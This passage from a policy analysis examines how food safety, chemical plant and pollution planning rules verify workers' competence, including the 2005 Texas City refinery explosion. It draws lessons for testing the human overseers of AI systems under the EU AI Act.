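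Examining one manager per shift costs less than examining every cook, and the manager has the authority to throw away a bad batch. Interface's tiers for AI similarly separate overseers of high-risk systems from most staff. But a kitchen manager supervises people who handle the food, whereas the caseworker handles each file herself. If her agency certified only her team leader, she would be reading the payslips without having been tested.

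Food factories have a third arrangement. The federal regulation reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Food safety plan* requires a "preventive controls qualified individual" to prepare the plan or oversee its preparation. A person can qualify through a recognised course or an equivalent, or through job experience. Experienced workers who missed the course can therefore qualify, but the factory doesn't have to test them, so it relies on their work history instead of a training record.

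Early evidence favoured certificates. FDA's 2004 and 2009 reports found a correlation between certified managers and better control of certain risks in many types of food business, according to the history in its *Retail Food Risk Factor Study*. The agency's 2023 report also cites work by Cates and colleagues and by Brown and colleagues in which having a certified manager was associated with better knowledge and better inspection scores. These correlations do not show whether legally requiring the manager of a badly run restaurant to take the examination would improve the restaurant.

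### Certificates and management systems in the same restaurants

The FDA's more recent studies compare certified managers with food safety management systems, the agency's term for a kitchen's procedures, training and monitoring. Such a system resembles a HACCP plan but can be less formal, and a manager may leave much of it unwritten.

In 2017 and 2018, 22 FDA specialists made unannounced visits to 421 fast-food and 430 full-service restaurants. They spent about 76 minutes in each fast-food restaurant and 100 minutes in each full-service one, checking ten practices such as handwashing, cooling and cold storage. They marked a practice out of compliance if they saw a single lapse. They also asked whether the restaurant employed a certified manager and whether that manager was in charge at the time. Finally, they scored the management system from 1 (nonexistent) to 4 (well developed and mostly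 written down).

Restaurants with a certified manager in charge broke fewer rules than those that employed none. The difference nearly disappeared when the FDA put both factors into one statistical model, along with menu complexity and whether the restaurant belonged to a group with several outlets.

| Practices out of compliance, out of ten | Fast food | Full service |
|---|---|---|
| No certified manager employed | 3.20 | 4.82 |
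| Certified manager in charge | 2.62 | 4.16 |
| Difference | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Difference with the other factors in the model | about 0.1 | about 0.1 |
| Reduction for each extra point on the management system score, same model | 0.85 | 0.87 |

The remaining 0.1 was not statistically significant, although the published figures are consistent with a benefit of up to about half a practice. The management system was by far the strongest predictor. Fast-food restaurants with no system had an average of 4.5 practices out of compliance, compared with 1.5 for those with a well-developed, written system. In full-service restaurants, the averages were 5.3 and 2.2, but only 11 of the 430 had such a system.

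The FDA concluded that management systems, and not certified managers, predict compliance. This describes the model correctly, but it doesn't show that the examination is useless. Certified managers may improve compliance by building better systems, and a model that compares only restaurants with equally good systems leaves out that benefit. In fast food, restaurants with a certified manager in charge scored 2.80 for their systems, against 2.19 for those without one. In full service, the scores were 2.18 and 1.62. At 0.85 practices per point, the fast-food difference in systems would account for 0.52 of the original compliance gap of 0.58. In full service, it would account for 0.49 of 0.66.

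Conscientious owners could also explain these figures. Such an owner may write good procedures and also pay for the manager's examination, without either causing the other. The model controls for whether a restaurant belongs to a group with several outlets, which had far better systems than single restaurants, but it can't control for conscientiousness. The FDA suggests cautiously that certified managers may enhance management systems, but its data can't show whether they do.

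The evidence for management systems has the same weakness. An FDA fact sheet on the study is headed "Food Safety Management Systems Play a Major Role in Compliance", which is a stronger claim than an observational study can support, because good owners may have both good systems and clean kitchens. The same specialist also scored the system and counted the lapses, so one judgement could have influenced the other. Even the FDA's largest models explained only about 30 per cent of the differences between fast-food restaurants and 23 per cent of those between full-service ones.

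The pattern does recur in delis. In the 2015–2016 study, delis with no system averaged 4.6 practices out of compliance and those with a well-developed one averaged 2.4, according to another FDA fact sheet. *The Next Chapter in Retail Food Safety* (Tran, 2026) reports results for 438 delis visited between 2019 and 2022. The average was 4.37 in delis with no system, 3.38 and 2.52 at the two levels in between, and 1.95 in delis with a well-developed, written system. Repetition makes a chance result very unlikely, but the deli studies share the restaurant study's design and therefore its problems.

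### What the management system score measures

In the restaurant study, specialists scored the systems by interviewing the person in charge about one kind of risk, such as poor hygiene, which the FDA had selected at random. They checked whether she could state the critical limits that applied in her restaurant, describe the steps that kept food within them, name the employees responsible and produce written materials. The study therefore does not simply compare a process duty with an outcome duty.

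Much of this is an oral examination of the manager, who would get a low score if she could not explain how her kitchen cooled its soup, even if head office had sent her an excellent manual. The strongest predictor of compliance was therefore partly a measure of what the manager knew about her own kitchen. It may have predicted compliance better than the certificate did because the certificate tests general knowledge of food safety.

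That fits the experiments on AI, in which general knowledge of AI poorly predicted who caught its errors. An inspector of high-risk AI could easily adapt the FDA's questions, asking a caseworker how the software typically goes wrong in housing claims, what she does when its income figure conflicts with a payslip, and who can switch it off. Choosing the topic at random would make the answers harder to rehearse, though good answers would still be evidence only of knowledge.

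The certified manager's presence also seems to matter. Full-service restaurants whose certified manager was away during the visit averaged 4.93 practices out of compliance, slightly more than restaurants that employed no certified manager. The average was 5.50 where the certified manager was present but someone else was in charge, although there were only 16 such restaurants. These differences could be due to chance, but they don't support the idea that a certificate helps when its holder is absent or not in charge.

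### What happens when the law requires them

Legislators need to know the effect of requiring certification, which may differ from the effect of having a certified manager. Restaurants that certify their managers voluntarily are probably unusual, and those that do so because the law requires it may only want the certificate. The FDA recorded which rules applied in each place, so its data allow a rough comparison of requiring training with requiring an examination.

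Fast-food restaurants had almost the same number of practices out of compliance where the law required training for food handlers (2.83) as where it did not (2.75). Full-service restaurants did slightly better with the requirement (4.25 against 4.64), but the difference was no longer significant once the FDA's larger model included other factors. This category may also obscure the difference between requiring training and requiring a test, which is the distinction that matters most here. The FDA's report refers to the same requirement both as training and as a food handler card, and the FDA's *Retail Food Store Data Collection Form* (2024) shows that a jurisdiction may require training, a test or both before issuing such a card.

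Laws that require a certified manager increase the number of certified managers, but in full-service restaurants they were associated with slightly worse compliance, and this association was significant in the larger model. The examination itself is unlikely to be the cause. Places with worse restaurants are probably more willing to pass such a law, or they differ in some way that the FDA did not record. In fast-food restaurants, the requirement made no visible difference to compliance.

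In the larger model, there was also weak evidence of an effect from the managers' own status in full-service restaurants, but no two groups differed significantly after the FDA corrected for the number of comparisons. Overall, the data give no good reason to prefer either compulsory training or compulsory certification over the other. They do show that a government can get people certified without any visible improvement in their work, and an AI regulator that counted certificates would not notice the lack of improvement.

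In these data, compliance also did not differ significantly between places that published restaurants' inspection results and places that did not, or between places that graded restaurants and places that did not. Again, places that publish results may have had worse restaurants to begin with. FSIS's postings may work differently, because a supermarket chain that buys chicken in bulk has more reason to look up a plant than a diner has to look up a restaurant.

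### Knowing the rule and following it

Handwashing shows most clearly that knowledge is not enough, because almost all food workers must know they should do it. Specialists still saw a handwashing failure in 59 per cent of fast-food restaurants and 74 per cent of full-service ones, although most had a certified manager in charge.

The FDA found that in 67 per cent of full-service restaurants at least one employee did not wash their hands when required, and in 48 per cent at least one washed them improperly. In fast food the figures were 46 and 39 per cent. Some employees may not know every occasion that requires washing, such as after touching raw chicken and before putting on gloves. But a cook with six orders waiting can also know the rule and not wash. These lapses happened while an FDA visitor was watching, so ordinary practice is probably no better.

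Workers' own explanations also suggest that training alone doesn't ensure compliance. *Compliance to food safety standards*, a study of hotels in Ghana, reports that many food handlers had received training on the job, though not routinely, and that compliance was low. The barriers they named included a lack of training, but also time pressure, missing equipment, poor monitoring and forgetfulness. Another course would not fix a shortage of equipment. However, people may prefer to blame their circumstances, and the study's results don't generalise beyond its hotels.

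Cooking raw meat to the right temperature was the best-controlled practice in the American restaurants. Where specialists could observe it, 5 per cent of fast-food restaurants and 21 per cent of full-service restaurants failed. The fast-food rate may be lower because many of those kitchens cook with timers and fixed settings, so safe cooking doesn't depend on anyone remembering it. Nothing similar prompts a cook to wash her hands. For the caseworker, the equivalent of a timer would be software that withholds its recommendation until she has entered the income from the payslip herself.

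### A written system for every kitchen

The FDA has now moved towards requiring management systems, first in its *Supplement to the 2022 Food Code* and again in the 2026 edition. Within four years of a state or local government adopting the code, food businesses must have a written management system, use it during all hours of operation and show it to inspectors on request. The regulator may exempt businesses that pose minimal risk. Morrison Foerster's *FDA Releases 2026 Food Code* (2026) stresses that the code is only a model and binds nobody until a government adopts it.

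The studies support this policy less strongly than the large differences suggest. Most kitchens that had written systems by 2018 had chosen to write them. A restaurant that bought a template to satisfy an inspector would have the same document without the habits that produced it. Tran's slides on the delis suggest that most of the benefit comes before the system is written down. A well-developed system, which could be largely oral, was associated with 0.86 fewer out-of-compliance practices than an underdeveloped one, and having it mostly in writing was associated with a further 0.57 fewer.

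The code also doesn't yet specify what the system must contain, since the FDA has reserved that section for later. A committee is developing a template that inspectors will use to assess the systems. If the template keeps the questions that the FDA's specialists asked, inspectors will test whether managers understand their own procedures. If inspectors only have to check that the document exists, restaurants will be able to comply without anyone having read it.

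State and local governments will adopt the code at different times, which gives researchers a better comparison than any the FDA has had. They could measure the same kitchens before and after the requirement takes effect, and compare the change with the change in places where it doesn't yet apply. They will have to wait, because the next round of deli visits ends in September 2027, before most businesses will need a written system.

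## Chemical plants: proof that workers understood their training

US law requires chemical plants and refineries to check that the people who run dangerous equipment understood their training, and to record how they checked. It does not specify what the training must cover for each piece of equipment or how difficult the check must be. The 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery shows what can go wrong when a company's training omits a serious hazard and its records are unreliable.

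Two federal agencies regulate these plants. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) protects workers through its process safety management standard, which dates from 1992. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) protects the surrounding public and environment through its risk management rule. Many plants must follow both rules.

OSHA's current standard, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (eCFR), covers listed chemicals above set quantities and most sites that hold at least 10,000 pounds of flammable gas or liquid in one place. Employers must analyse the hazards of each process and update the analysis at least every five years. They must also write operating procedures, maintain equipment, manage changes and investigate incidents. This is mostly management-based regulation, since each employer works out its own hazards and controls. The EPA's rule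 requires similar precautions, and plants must also file a plan with the agency that includes their recent accidents.

### The "received and understood" test

The training paragraph of OSHA's standard combines both kinds of duty.

| Provision | What the employer must do | Kind of duty |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training | Train operators in an overview of the process and its operating procedures before they start, with emphasis on hazards and emergency shutdown | Process |
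| Operators already in post in May 1992 | Train them, or certify in writing that they have the required knowledge, skills and abilities | Process, or outcome on the employer's word |
| Refresher training | Repeat the training at least every three years | Process |
| Documentation | Ascertain that each operator has "received and understood" the training, and record the operator's name, the date and the means of verification | Both |

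An employer has not met the duty if an operator attends the course but understands nothing. In a guide to its training requirements, OSHA says employers must set goals for the training and evaluate whether employees understood the subjects or acquired the skills. The EPA's rule, as reproduced in J. J. Keller's *68.71 Training*, repeats the documentation requirement almost word for word. For a less hazardous class of processes, the EPA lets the employer choose by requiring that operators be "trained or tested competent".

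The record must say how the employer verified understanding, but it can omit the result. An employer could write "oral quiz, 12 March" and leave out the questions, answers and score. OSHA's standard sets no pass mark and does not list acceptable methods. An employer might even try to comply by just asking the class whether everyone had followed. An inspector could object that this ascertains nothing, but she could not cite a written minimum.

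The test also measures only whether workers understood the course, which may not cover what the job requires. If a welfare agency's course on its benefits software never mentions that the software mixes up tenants with the same surname, a caseworker can understand every slide and still miss the error. At a chemical plant, the employer must base the training on its operating procedures, which must cover the consequences of exceeding safe limits. An employer that omits a serious hazard may therefore be breaking another part of the standard, but the training record won't show the omission.

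OSHA's non-binding guidance appendix is much more demanding. It recommends that employers write measurable objectives before training begins, stating what employees will do to demonstrate competence and what counts as acceptable performance. It suggests that control-room staff practise on a simulated panel that displays faults. If employees know less than expected, the employer should change the course, retrain them or hold refreshers more often. An agency that followed this advice would give its caseworkers files with planted errors and decide in advance how many they had to catch, although the binding text would let it use a quiz instead.

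### What an inspector can prove

An inspector can check compliance with most of the training paragraph from the employer's records. She compares the training dates with the dates on which operators started, looks for anyone whose last refresher was more than three years ago, and reads how the employer verified understanding. A missing date or a blank entry is easy to prove.

Weak verification is harder to prove. An inspector could ask an operator what he would do if liquid were entering a tower and none were leaving. If the operator couldn't answer, that would be evidence that his employer had never verified that he understood his training, but the employer could reply that the operator had passed a quiz two years earlier and since forgotten the material. The inspector also needs to know the equipment to choose the question and judge the answer. A lack of citations for poor verification therefore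 doesn't show that a plant's tests are good, because the plant may never have had an inspector who could recognise a bad one.

*Refinery Explosion and Fire* (CSB, 2007), the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board's report on the 2005 Texas City explosion, found that OSHA had carried out very few comprehensive process safety inspections beforehand and that only a limited number of its inspectors had the specialised training to do them. OSHA concentrated on workplaces with high injury rates, but the refinery's rate in 2004 was the lowest in its history and about a third of the industry average, even though three people died in accidents there that year.

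OSHA inspected the refinery several times in those years, mainly after deaths, but did not identify the likelihood of a catastrophe. After the explosion it found 301 wilful violations, and BP paid a fine of more than $21 million, then the largest in OSHA's history. The number of citations depended heavily on how thoroughly OSHA inspected. Even after the explosion, it did not comprehensively inspect the other 29 process units.

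### What the operators at Texas City did not understand

On 23 March 2005, BP operators restarted a unit that makes components for petrol, after a maintenance shutdown. They had to pump liquid hydrocarbons into a 170-foot distillation tower and send liquid from it to storage. But an operator had closed the outlet valve, and the crew filled the tower for more than three hours without removing any liquid. At 1.04 pm the liquid was 158 feet deep, but the control system showed 7.9 feet.

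The tower overflowed into a pipe at the top, and the weight of the liquid in that pipe forced open three relief valves. Liquid poured into an old disposal drum and shot out of its stack. The vapour ignited, probably when an idling pickup truck backfired. The explosion killed 15 contractors working in or near temporary trailers and injured 180 other people.

The operators did not understand the simple principle of material balance, which is that whatever enters a tower must either leave it or stay inside. An operator who subtracts the outflow from the inflow can tell that the tower is filling up even if the level gauge is wrong. BP made this check harder than it should have been, because the screen that showed liquid leaving the unit did not show how much was entering. An overseer of AI needs the same ability to notice from independent evidence that an automated system is mistaken.

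The operators did see the pressure in the tower rise sharply several times and tried to lower it each time, but they did not effectively question why it kept rising. Shortly after 1 pm their absent supervisor phoned and suggested opening a valve to relieve the pressure, but nobody on the call discussed whether the tower was too full.

The CSB found that BP had not taught its control-room operators about the danger of overfilling a tower or how to calculate a material balance. Their training consisted of a basic course for new employees, two days of general troubleshooting, computer tutorials and instruction on the job. The tutorials covered facts such as which alarm belonged to which piece of equipment. Trainees practised a startup only if one happened during their on-the-job training. BP expected operators to spend five hours a year reviewing startup and shutdown procedures, but those procedures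 did not explain how to calculate a material balance either.

If BP had tested its operators thoroughly on these courses, they might all have passed. The board operator would then have received and understood his training but still not known the one calculation that could have shown him the tower was overfilling.

Experience had not filled the gap either, and may have made it worse. In 15 of the previous 19 startups, the liquid had risen above the range of the gauge, and in eight it had stayed there for more than an hour. None of those startups ended in disaster, so the crew had reason to think that a high level was normal. Rules that accept years of experience as proof of competence risk approving people whose experience has misled them in the same way.

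### How BP assessed its operators

In 2004, BP audited how its refinery units trained and assessed their operators. It found that only 25 per cent of this unit's operators received a performance appraisal each year. The person responsible for those appraisals had a record showing all of them complete in both 2003 and 2004. The audits also found no individual development plans for the unit's operators in either year.

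The false figure shows that a company can report a check on its staff that mostly did not happen. It does not prove that BP broke OSHA's training paragraph, because appraisals are not the same as the verification OSHA requires. An inspector who saw only the 100 per cent figure would have had no reason to worry. The audit, which reviewed the unit's records, found a very different figure, and the CSB later pointed out the contradiction.

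Records of practice drills had a similar fault. In 2001, BP planned either a simulator or a programme of "gun drills", in which a crew talks through how it would handle a dangerous situation. BP later stated in its documents that it had developed such a programme, but auditors found no evidence of one in 2003 and 2004. The board operator's training file listed a single drill, in May 2004, for which BP recorded only the names of those who attended.

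An independent panel chaired by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, found that BP's computer-based training often could not adequately assess a worker's overall knowledge and skill. BP had turned to computers to save money. Between 1998 and 2004, the training budget for its sites in the area fell from $2.8 million to $1.4 million, and the training staff shrank from 28 people to eight. The unit's training coordinator spent about 5 per cent of his time training workers.

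BP kept the training that OSHA required and cut much of the rest. A 1999 cost-cutting plan proposed eliminating all training that OSHA did not require for an unspecified "short term". The 2003 and 2004 budgets paid for initial job training and the compulsory refreshers, but not for training to make existing operators more competent. The legal duty probably saved the refreshers from the same cuts, which is an argument for having one. But a company under financial pressure can also treat the legal minimum as all it needs to provide, and an AI rule that prescribed a two-hour course might lead companies to provide only that.

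BP's training department had been asking for simulators since 2000, and an investigation into an earlier incident at the refinery had recommended considering them. After the explosion, the department's head wrote that BP could have given every unit several simulators for what the disaster would cost. BP's neighbouring chemical plant already used them, and so did its Cherry Point refinery, reportedly with good results.

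### Fatigue, staffing and instruments

Better training might have prevented the explosion, but the CSB gives many other causes and does not calculate how much each contributed.

The board operator had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row. He slept five to six hours a night, about an hour and a half less than usual, and the CSB calculated his sleep debt at 43.5 hours. Fatigue makes people focus on one problem and miss others, which would help explain why he dealt with the pressure but not its cause. Even if he had passed a demanding examination in January, he could still have missed the overfilling in March.

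He also had too much to do. According to BP's own assessment, running his three units took 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift under normal conditions, and a startup needs far more attention. Since 1999, BP's staff had several times recommended adding a second board operator for startups. The only supervisor on shift who knew the unit well left that morning because of a family emergency, and BP did not replace him with anyone who knew it well.

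His instruments were also unreliable. The level gauge showed the liquid falling while it was rising, the high-level alarm failed to sound, and the sight glass, a window for checking the level by eye, was too dirty to use. Supervisors started the unit although staff had reported that the gauge and the sight glass were faulty. Even with the tower overflowing, far fewer people would have died if BP had connected the disposal drum to a flare, which burns off escaping gas, or had put the trailers further away.

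A simulator test with a broken gauge and a closed outlet would probably have revealed that the operators did not understand overfilling. BP could then have taught them the calculation, which is a good reason to prefer such a test to a quiz on the course. But BP would have learned nothing from it about the sleep, staffing or repairs its operators needed. The CSB warns that investigators who stop at the operator's mistake tend to recommend retraining or replacing the operator, and then believe they have solved the problem. Regulators who test only overseers risk doing the same.

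### Whether the rules reduced accidents

Nobody has clearly shown whether OSHA's standard or the EPA's rule made chemical plants safer, let alone whether the training paragraph did. The best early data come from plans that the EPA required plants to file. Kleindorfer, Belke and colleagues (2003), in *Accident Epidemiology and the U.S. Chemical Industry*, analysed filings from more than 15,000 facilities, most of which reported no accidents in the previous five years.

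These filings are a poor baseline for judging the rules' effect. Plants filed them between 1999 and 2001, so the accidents date from the mid-1990s onwards, when OSHA's standard already applied to many of the same plants. OSHA had also phased in its requirements, giving employers until May 1997 to finish their first hazard analyses. Comparing regulated plants with unregulated ones is also a poor test, because the rules apply to plants with large quantities of dangerous chemicals, which are the most likely to have serious accidents.

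Because serious accidents are rare, any comparison takes a long time. Suppose a rule covers 1,000 plants, and each has a 1 per cent chance of a serious accident in any year. There would be about ten accidents a year, but chance alone would often produce seven or thirteen. If the rule prevented a fifth of them, researchers would need about 35 years of data before the rule and another 35 after it to have a good chance of detecting the change. If it prevented half, they would need about five years on each side. A rule with a modest benefit could therefore appear ineffective for decades.

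SEJ's *Chemical Accidents Rise as Trump Admin Proposes Weakening Safety Rules* (2026), a news digest for environmental journalists, reports that hazardous releases that killed or injured people rose by nearly 50 per cent in recent years. This is discouraging, but the rise could reflect more activity, older equipment or better reporting, and it doesn't show what would have happened without the rules.

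Events that are more common than disasters provide evidence sooner. Texas City had only one explosion of this kind, but the liquid rose above the gauge's range in 79 per cent of the earlier startups, and BP could have learned this within a few months of looking. Minor injuries were also common enough to count, but they mostly measured a different danger, because a refinery can prevent falls and cuts while its towers overfill.

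In AI oversight, an agency would get similarly early evidence by measuring the share of the software's errors that its caseworkers catch, whereas a scandal over wrongful refusals might take years to emerge.

### Which safety training works

Research on workplace training can partly replace the missing accident data, because researchers can measure knowledge and behaviour much sooner than deaths. *Relative Effectiveness of Worker Safety and Health Training Methods* (Burke, Sarpy and colleagues, 2006) combined 95 studies with about 21,000 participants and sorted the training by how actively people took part. Lectures, videos and pamphlets were the least active, programmed instruction was in the middle, and the most active were hands-on practice and behavioural modelling, in which people watch a task and then perform it.

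More engaging training led to greater gains in knowledge and larger reductions in accidents, injuries and illness. All the methods improved behaviour. If this holds for overseers, an employer would get better results by having caseworkers practise on real files than by showing them slides, though slides would still help.

Robson, Stephenson and colleagues (2012) were more cautious in *A Systematic Review of the Effectiveness of Occupational Health and Safety Training*. They accepted only randomised trials published between 1996 and 2007, and identified 22. They found strong evidence that training improves how workers behave, but insufficient evidence that it reduces injuries, illness or symptoms. They also found too little evidence to conclude that highly engaging training has a greater effect on behaviour than less engaging training.

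The two reviews disagree mainly because they use different evidence. Burke and colleagues included studies without random assignment, in which a company that pays for hands-on training may also take more care in other ways. Robson and colleagues avoided much of that problem but had few trials left, and because injuries are uncommon, a small trial can easily miss a real reduction. A regulator can more safely conclude that training changes what people do, and that practice probably works better than lectures, than promise that training alone will greatly reduce harm.

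Even the finding on behaviour applies only partly to AI. Much of the research concerns safe habits, such as lifting properly or wearing protective equipment, where workers can learn a fixed action and repeat it. An AI overseer's work is closer to diagnosing an overfilled tower from conflicting instruments. Neither review shows how well training prepares people for a rare fault that looks normal.

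### When workers distrust the system

Training and hazard plans also rely on workers to report what goes wrong. Gunningham and Sinclair (2009), in *Organizational Trust and the Limits of Management-Based Regulation*, examined why this often fails in Australian mining. A company's head office could design an impressive safety system and get the regulator's approval, while individual mines carried it out half-heartedly or only on paper. Mistrust between workers and managers was a large part of the reason.

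A miner who thinks managers care mainly about production has little reason to believe a new reporting form is for his benefit. He may expect blame if he reports a near accident, and he may suspect that the company has him sign that he has read a procedure to protect itself after an accident. He then writes as little as he can, and managers learn nothing from the tidy records they receive. Asking for more records makes the problem worse, because he sees each one as further proof of the company's motives.

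Their study relies on interviews and fieldwork, so it is better evidence of how systems fail than of how often they do. But its explanation fits Texas City well. The CSB found that BP did not encourage staff there to report safety problems, and that some feared retaliation if they did. It also described a "check the box" mentality, in which people completed safety paperwork even when they had not met the requirements. The CSB identified eight serious incidents involving the unit's disposal system between 1994 and 2004. Amoco, which owned the refinery until 1999, investigated three of them, and BP investigated none of the later ones. Three of the eight were never entered in any database. Workers who saw that reports led to nothing would have had another reason not to file them.

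Distrust would also affect competence tests. An agency could use its caseworkers' results on planted errors to improve the software and the training, or to decide whom to dismiss. If caseworkers expect dismissals, they will share the answers or overturn every doubtful recommendation, and the results will no longer measure how well they work. The agency could reduce this risk by publishing only office-wide results and involving caseworkers in designing the test. OSHA's standard involves workers to a lesser degree, by requiring employers to consult operators about how often to repeat their training. But if the law requires each overseer to be competent, the agency has to know who failed, so it can't keep every result anonymous.

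### The risk management rule in late 2026

Each recent administration has changed the EPA's rule. The EPA expanded it in 2017, but Sidley's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026) explains that the agency paused key provisions and many never took effect. A 2019 rule removed or weakened many of them, and a 2024 rule restored and extended them. Industry, states or environmental groups challenged each version in court. These reversals hinder research because few of the disputed provisions have applied long enough to affect the number of accidents.

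In February 2026 the EPA proposed to cut the rule back again. Its *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) lists 14 areas of change, including safer technology, employee participation, public information and outside audits. The agency offered two options for the audits, one of which would abolish the 2024 requirement, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *RMP Rulemaking Redux*. The agency expects the changes to save companies about $235 million to $242 million a year.

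Training is not among the 14 areas, so the "received and understood" test would remain. Its value depends on someone checking the employer's records, for example through audits. Texas City is mixed evidence for audits, because they found problems but managers did too little about them. BP's own audit found that most of the appraisals had not taken place, and an external audit in 2003 found that training was inadequate in most areas.

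The EPA justifies the cuts partly by saying that its requirements impose burdens "where there is not specific data available" to show that they reduce accidental releases. Asking for such data before imposing large costs is reasonable, but accidents are so rare that the data would often be missing even for a requirement that worked. The decision therefore depends largely on who has the burden of proof.

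The EPA extended the comment deadline to 11 May 2026. In August, Spencer Fane still expected a final rule before the end of the year (*EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, 2026), and Sidley predicted that opponents would challenge it in court. The 2024 version remains the law until the EPA finalises the changes, although several obligations the proposal would alter do not begin until May 2027 (Duvall, Lanham and colleagues, *RMP Rulemaking Redux Again*, 2026).

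## Pollution planning: what mandatory plans achieved

Toxic pollution is easier to study than chemical accidents because many factories release some every year and must report how much. In the 1990s, 14 American states adopted laws that made factories plan how to control their toxic chemicals. Researchers could then compare factories that had to plan with those that did not.

Massachusetts has the best-known of these laws. It comes close to a pure process duty, because a company must write a plan but does not have to carry it out. However, a state-certified planner must also sign the plan, and in many cases certification requires an examination.

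### What a plan contains

The Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act of 1989 covers companies in manufacturing and some other industries that have at least ten full-time workers and use large amounts of listed chemicals. According to MassDEP, the state's Department of Environmental Protection, the usual thresholds are 25,000 pounds a year for a chemical a company makes or processes and 10,000 pounds for one it uses in another way.

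Suppose a metal-finishing shop cleans its parts with a toxic solvent. Under the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 11*, the act's section on plans, the shop must work out how much solvent it uses now and expects to use, and how much becomes waste or escapes. It must then evaluate equipment, procedures and training that might reduce those amounts. For each measure it decides to adopt, it must give the expected cost and saving, and a timetable. Six months before the deadline, it must tell all employees about the plan and ask for suggestions. The state's regulation, MassDEP's *310 CMR 50.00*, also requires a diagram of how each chemical moves through the process and a calculation of what using it costs.

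The shop normally updates the plan every two years. It keeps the plan on its premises, where officials can ask to see it, and sends the state only a summary. According to MassDEP, the plan identifies the methods, "if any", that the company intends to use. The shop could therefore find that a water-based cleaner would work, decide against it and still comply. Coglianese and Lazer add that the full plans are confidential, so neighbours cannot use them to pressure a company.

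Many companies act on their plans anyway. In a 1997 survey that Coglianese and Lazer cite, about 80 per cent of plants reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. That is encouraging, but one small project was enough for a plant to be counted, and some plants would have made the same changes without a plan.

A similar law for AI would require a welfare agency to find out which of its software's errors its caseworkers miss, and to compare possible remedies. This would be more useful than a compulsory training presentation because the agency would learn about its own weaknesses, but the law would not require it to act on the results.

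### Who may certify a plan

The planner who certifies a plan must sign a statement, "under penalty of law", that the plan meets the requirements and shows a "good faith and reasonable effort" to identify and evaluate ways of using less. A senior manager must also sign, acknowledging that false information can lead to fines or imprisonment.

Under the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 12*, a planner can qualify by completing a course and passing a uniform state examination, or by having at least two years' relevant work experience. Planners who qualify by experience alone may certify plans only for their own employer. Certificates last up to two years, and planners must take continuing education to renew them. The state can revoke a certificate for fraud or gross negligence.

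The entry requirements are now stricter than that minimum. *Toxics Use Reduction Planners*, a guide from the state's Toxics Use Reduction Institute, says candidates need at least seven years of full-time work in a related field, although education can replace up to four of them. Those who want to certify plans for any company must still take the course and pass the examination, but in-house planners may not have to do either.

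Massachusetts therefore combines a process duty on the firm with an outcome duty on a person. The finishing shop must produce a plan, whatever the plan achieves, but the independent planner who signs it must first have shown some knowledge. One planner can serve many shops. An AI regulator could likewise examine the people who approve employers' training plans, which would help small firms that can't judge a course themselves. But an expert in training plans might still approve a sensible course from which the caseworkers learned nothing.

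The examination also tests planners' knowledge only at the time they take it. Planners renew their certificates by attending conferences and workshops, which shows only that they attended. In-house planners may never have taken the examination, and their employers have the most influence over whether they sign. Experience may compensate, since someone who has run the cleaning line for years probably knows where the solvent goes. But the operators at Texas City were also experienced, and they had learned on the job to treat an overfilled tower as normal.

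### When a duty to plan is enough

Coglianese and Lazer built a simple model of when a regulator should require firms to plan, to carry out their plans, or to do both. In the model, planning costs a firm *C*. The firm decides whether to plan when it can only estimate its expected net gain from carrying out the plan, *E(M)*. Once it has a plan, it learns its actual net gain, *M*, which can be negative.

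Without a law, the firm plans if the expected gain, *E(M)*, is greater than the cost of planning, *C*, and carries out the plan if the actual gain, *M*, is greater than zero. In the paper's example, a firm has a 10 per cent chance of finding a change that saves $1 million and a 90 per cent chance of finding nothing, so its expected gain is $100,000. It will plan voluntarily if planning costs $60,000, but not if planning costs $150,000, in which case it will never discover any saving.

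A duty to plan can solve that problem. The firm will plan if the expected penalty for not planning (the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught) exceeds $50,000, the amount by which planning costs more than the firm expects to gain from it. If the firm then finds the million-dollar saving, nobody has to force it to act. This is the theory behind the Massachusetts law. Toxic chemicals cost money to buy and to dispose of, so a company that studies its waste may find changes that save it money and benefit its neighbours.

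| Would the firm plan without a law? | Would it then carry out the plan? | What the law has to require |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| No | Yes | Planning |
| Yes | No | Carrying out the plan, with enough disclosure to stop the firm hiding what it found |
| No | No | Both |

Coglianese and Lazer think the last case is probably the most common. Food processors are an example. Investigators often can't trace an illness to one plant, so the plant responsible doesn't bear the full cost of its mistakes.

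The model also fits training, with the course as the plan and the work of making the course effective as carrying out the plan. Suppose a bank uses software that recommends whether to grant loans. A course for its loan officers would cost €20,000 and include an exercise showing how many of the software's errors they miss. The bank thinks there is an even chance that they miss a lot. If they do, practice with feedback and lighter caseloads would cost another €50,000 and prevent €80,000 in bad loans, a net gain of €30,000. If they already catch most errors, these extra measures would gain nothing.

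The bank's expected gain is €15,000, less than the price of the course, so it won't run the course voluntarily. A duty to train is enough, though, because if the exercise in the required course reveals a problem, the bank will pay for the rest to earn €30,000.

A welfare agency with the same costs has different incentives. If its caseworkers spot more wrongful refusals, tenants get most of the benefit, and the agency might save only €10,000 in appeals. Making the training work would leave it €40,000 worse off, so it will run the course and file the attendance list but do no more. To change that, the expected penalty for ineffective training would have to exceed €40,000. With a fine of €200,000, the authority would need to catch more than one in five of the agencies whose training had failed, and it can't catch them without measuring what caseworkers can do.

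An employer required only to train its staff will therefore make the training work when it bears enough of the loss from errors itself. Its share of the loss can vary with the type of error. A bank that grants a bad loan loses its own money, but if it wrongly refuses a good applicant, it loses only the profit on the loan, while the applicant may lose a home. A bank that designs its own course has good reason to teach staff to catch bad loans, but much less reason to teach them to catch wrongful refusals.

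Requiring results without requiring firms to look for problems can also discourage them from looking. Coglianese and Lazer add to their example a 10 per cent chance that planning uncovers a measure that benefits only the public, which the regulator would then force the firm to adopt at a cost of $2 million. The firm's expected gain falls from $100,000 to minus $100,000, so it would choose not to plan even if planning were free.

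Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act could have this effect, because it requires overseers to be competent but doesn't require anyone to test them. An employer that tests its overseers may learn that it has to retrain or replace them, and it creates evidence of a breach that wouldn't exist without the test. If a regulator wants employers to find out what their staff can't do, it needs to require testing as well as competence.

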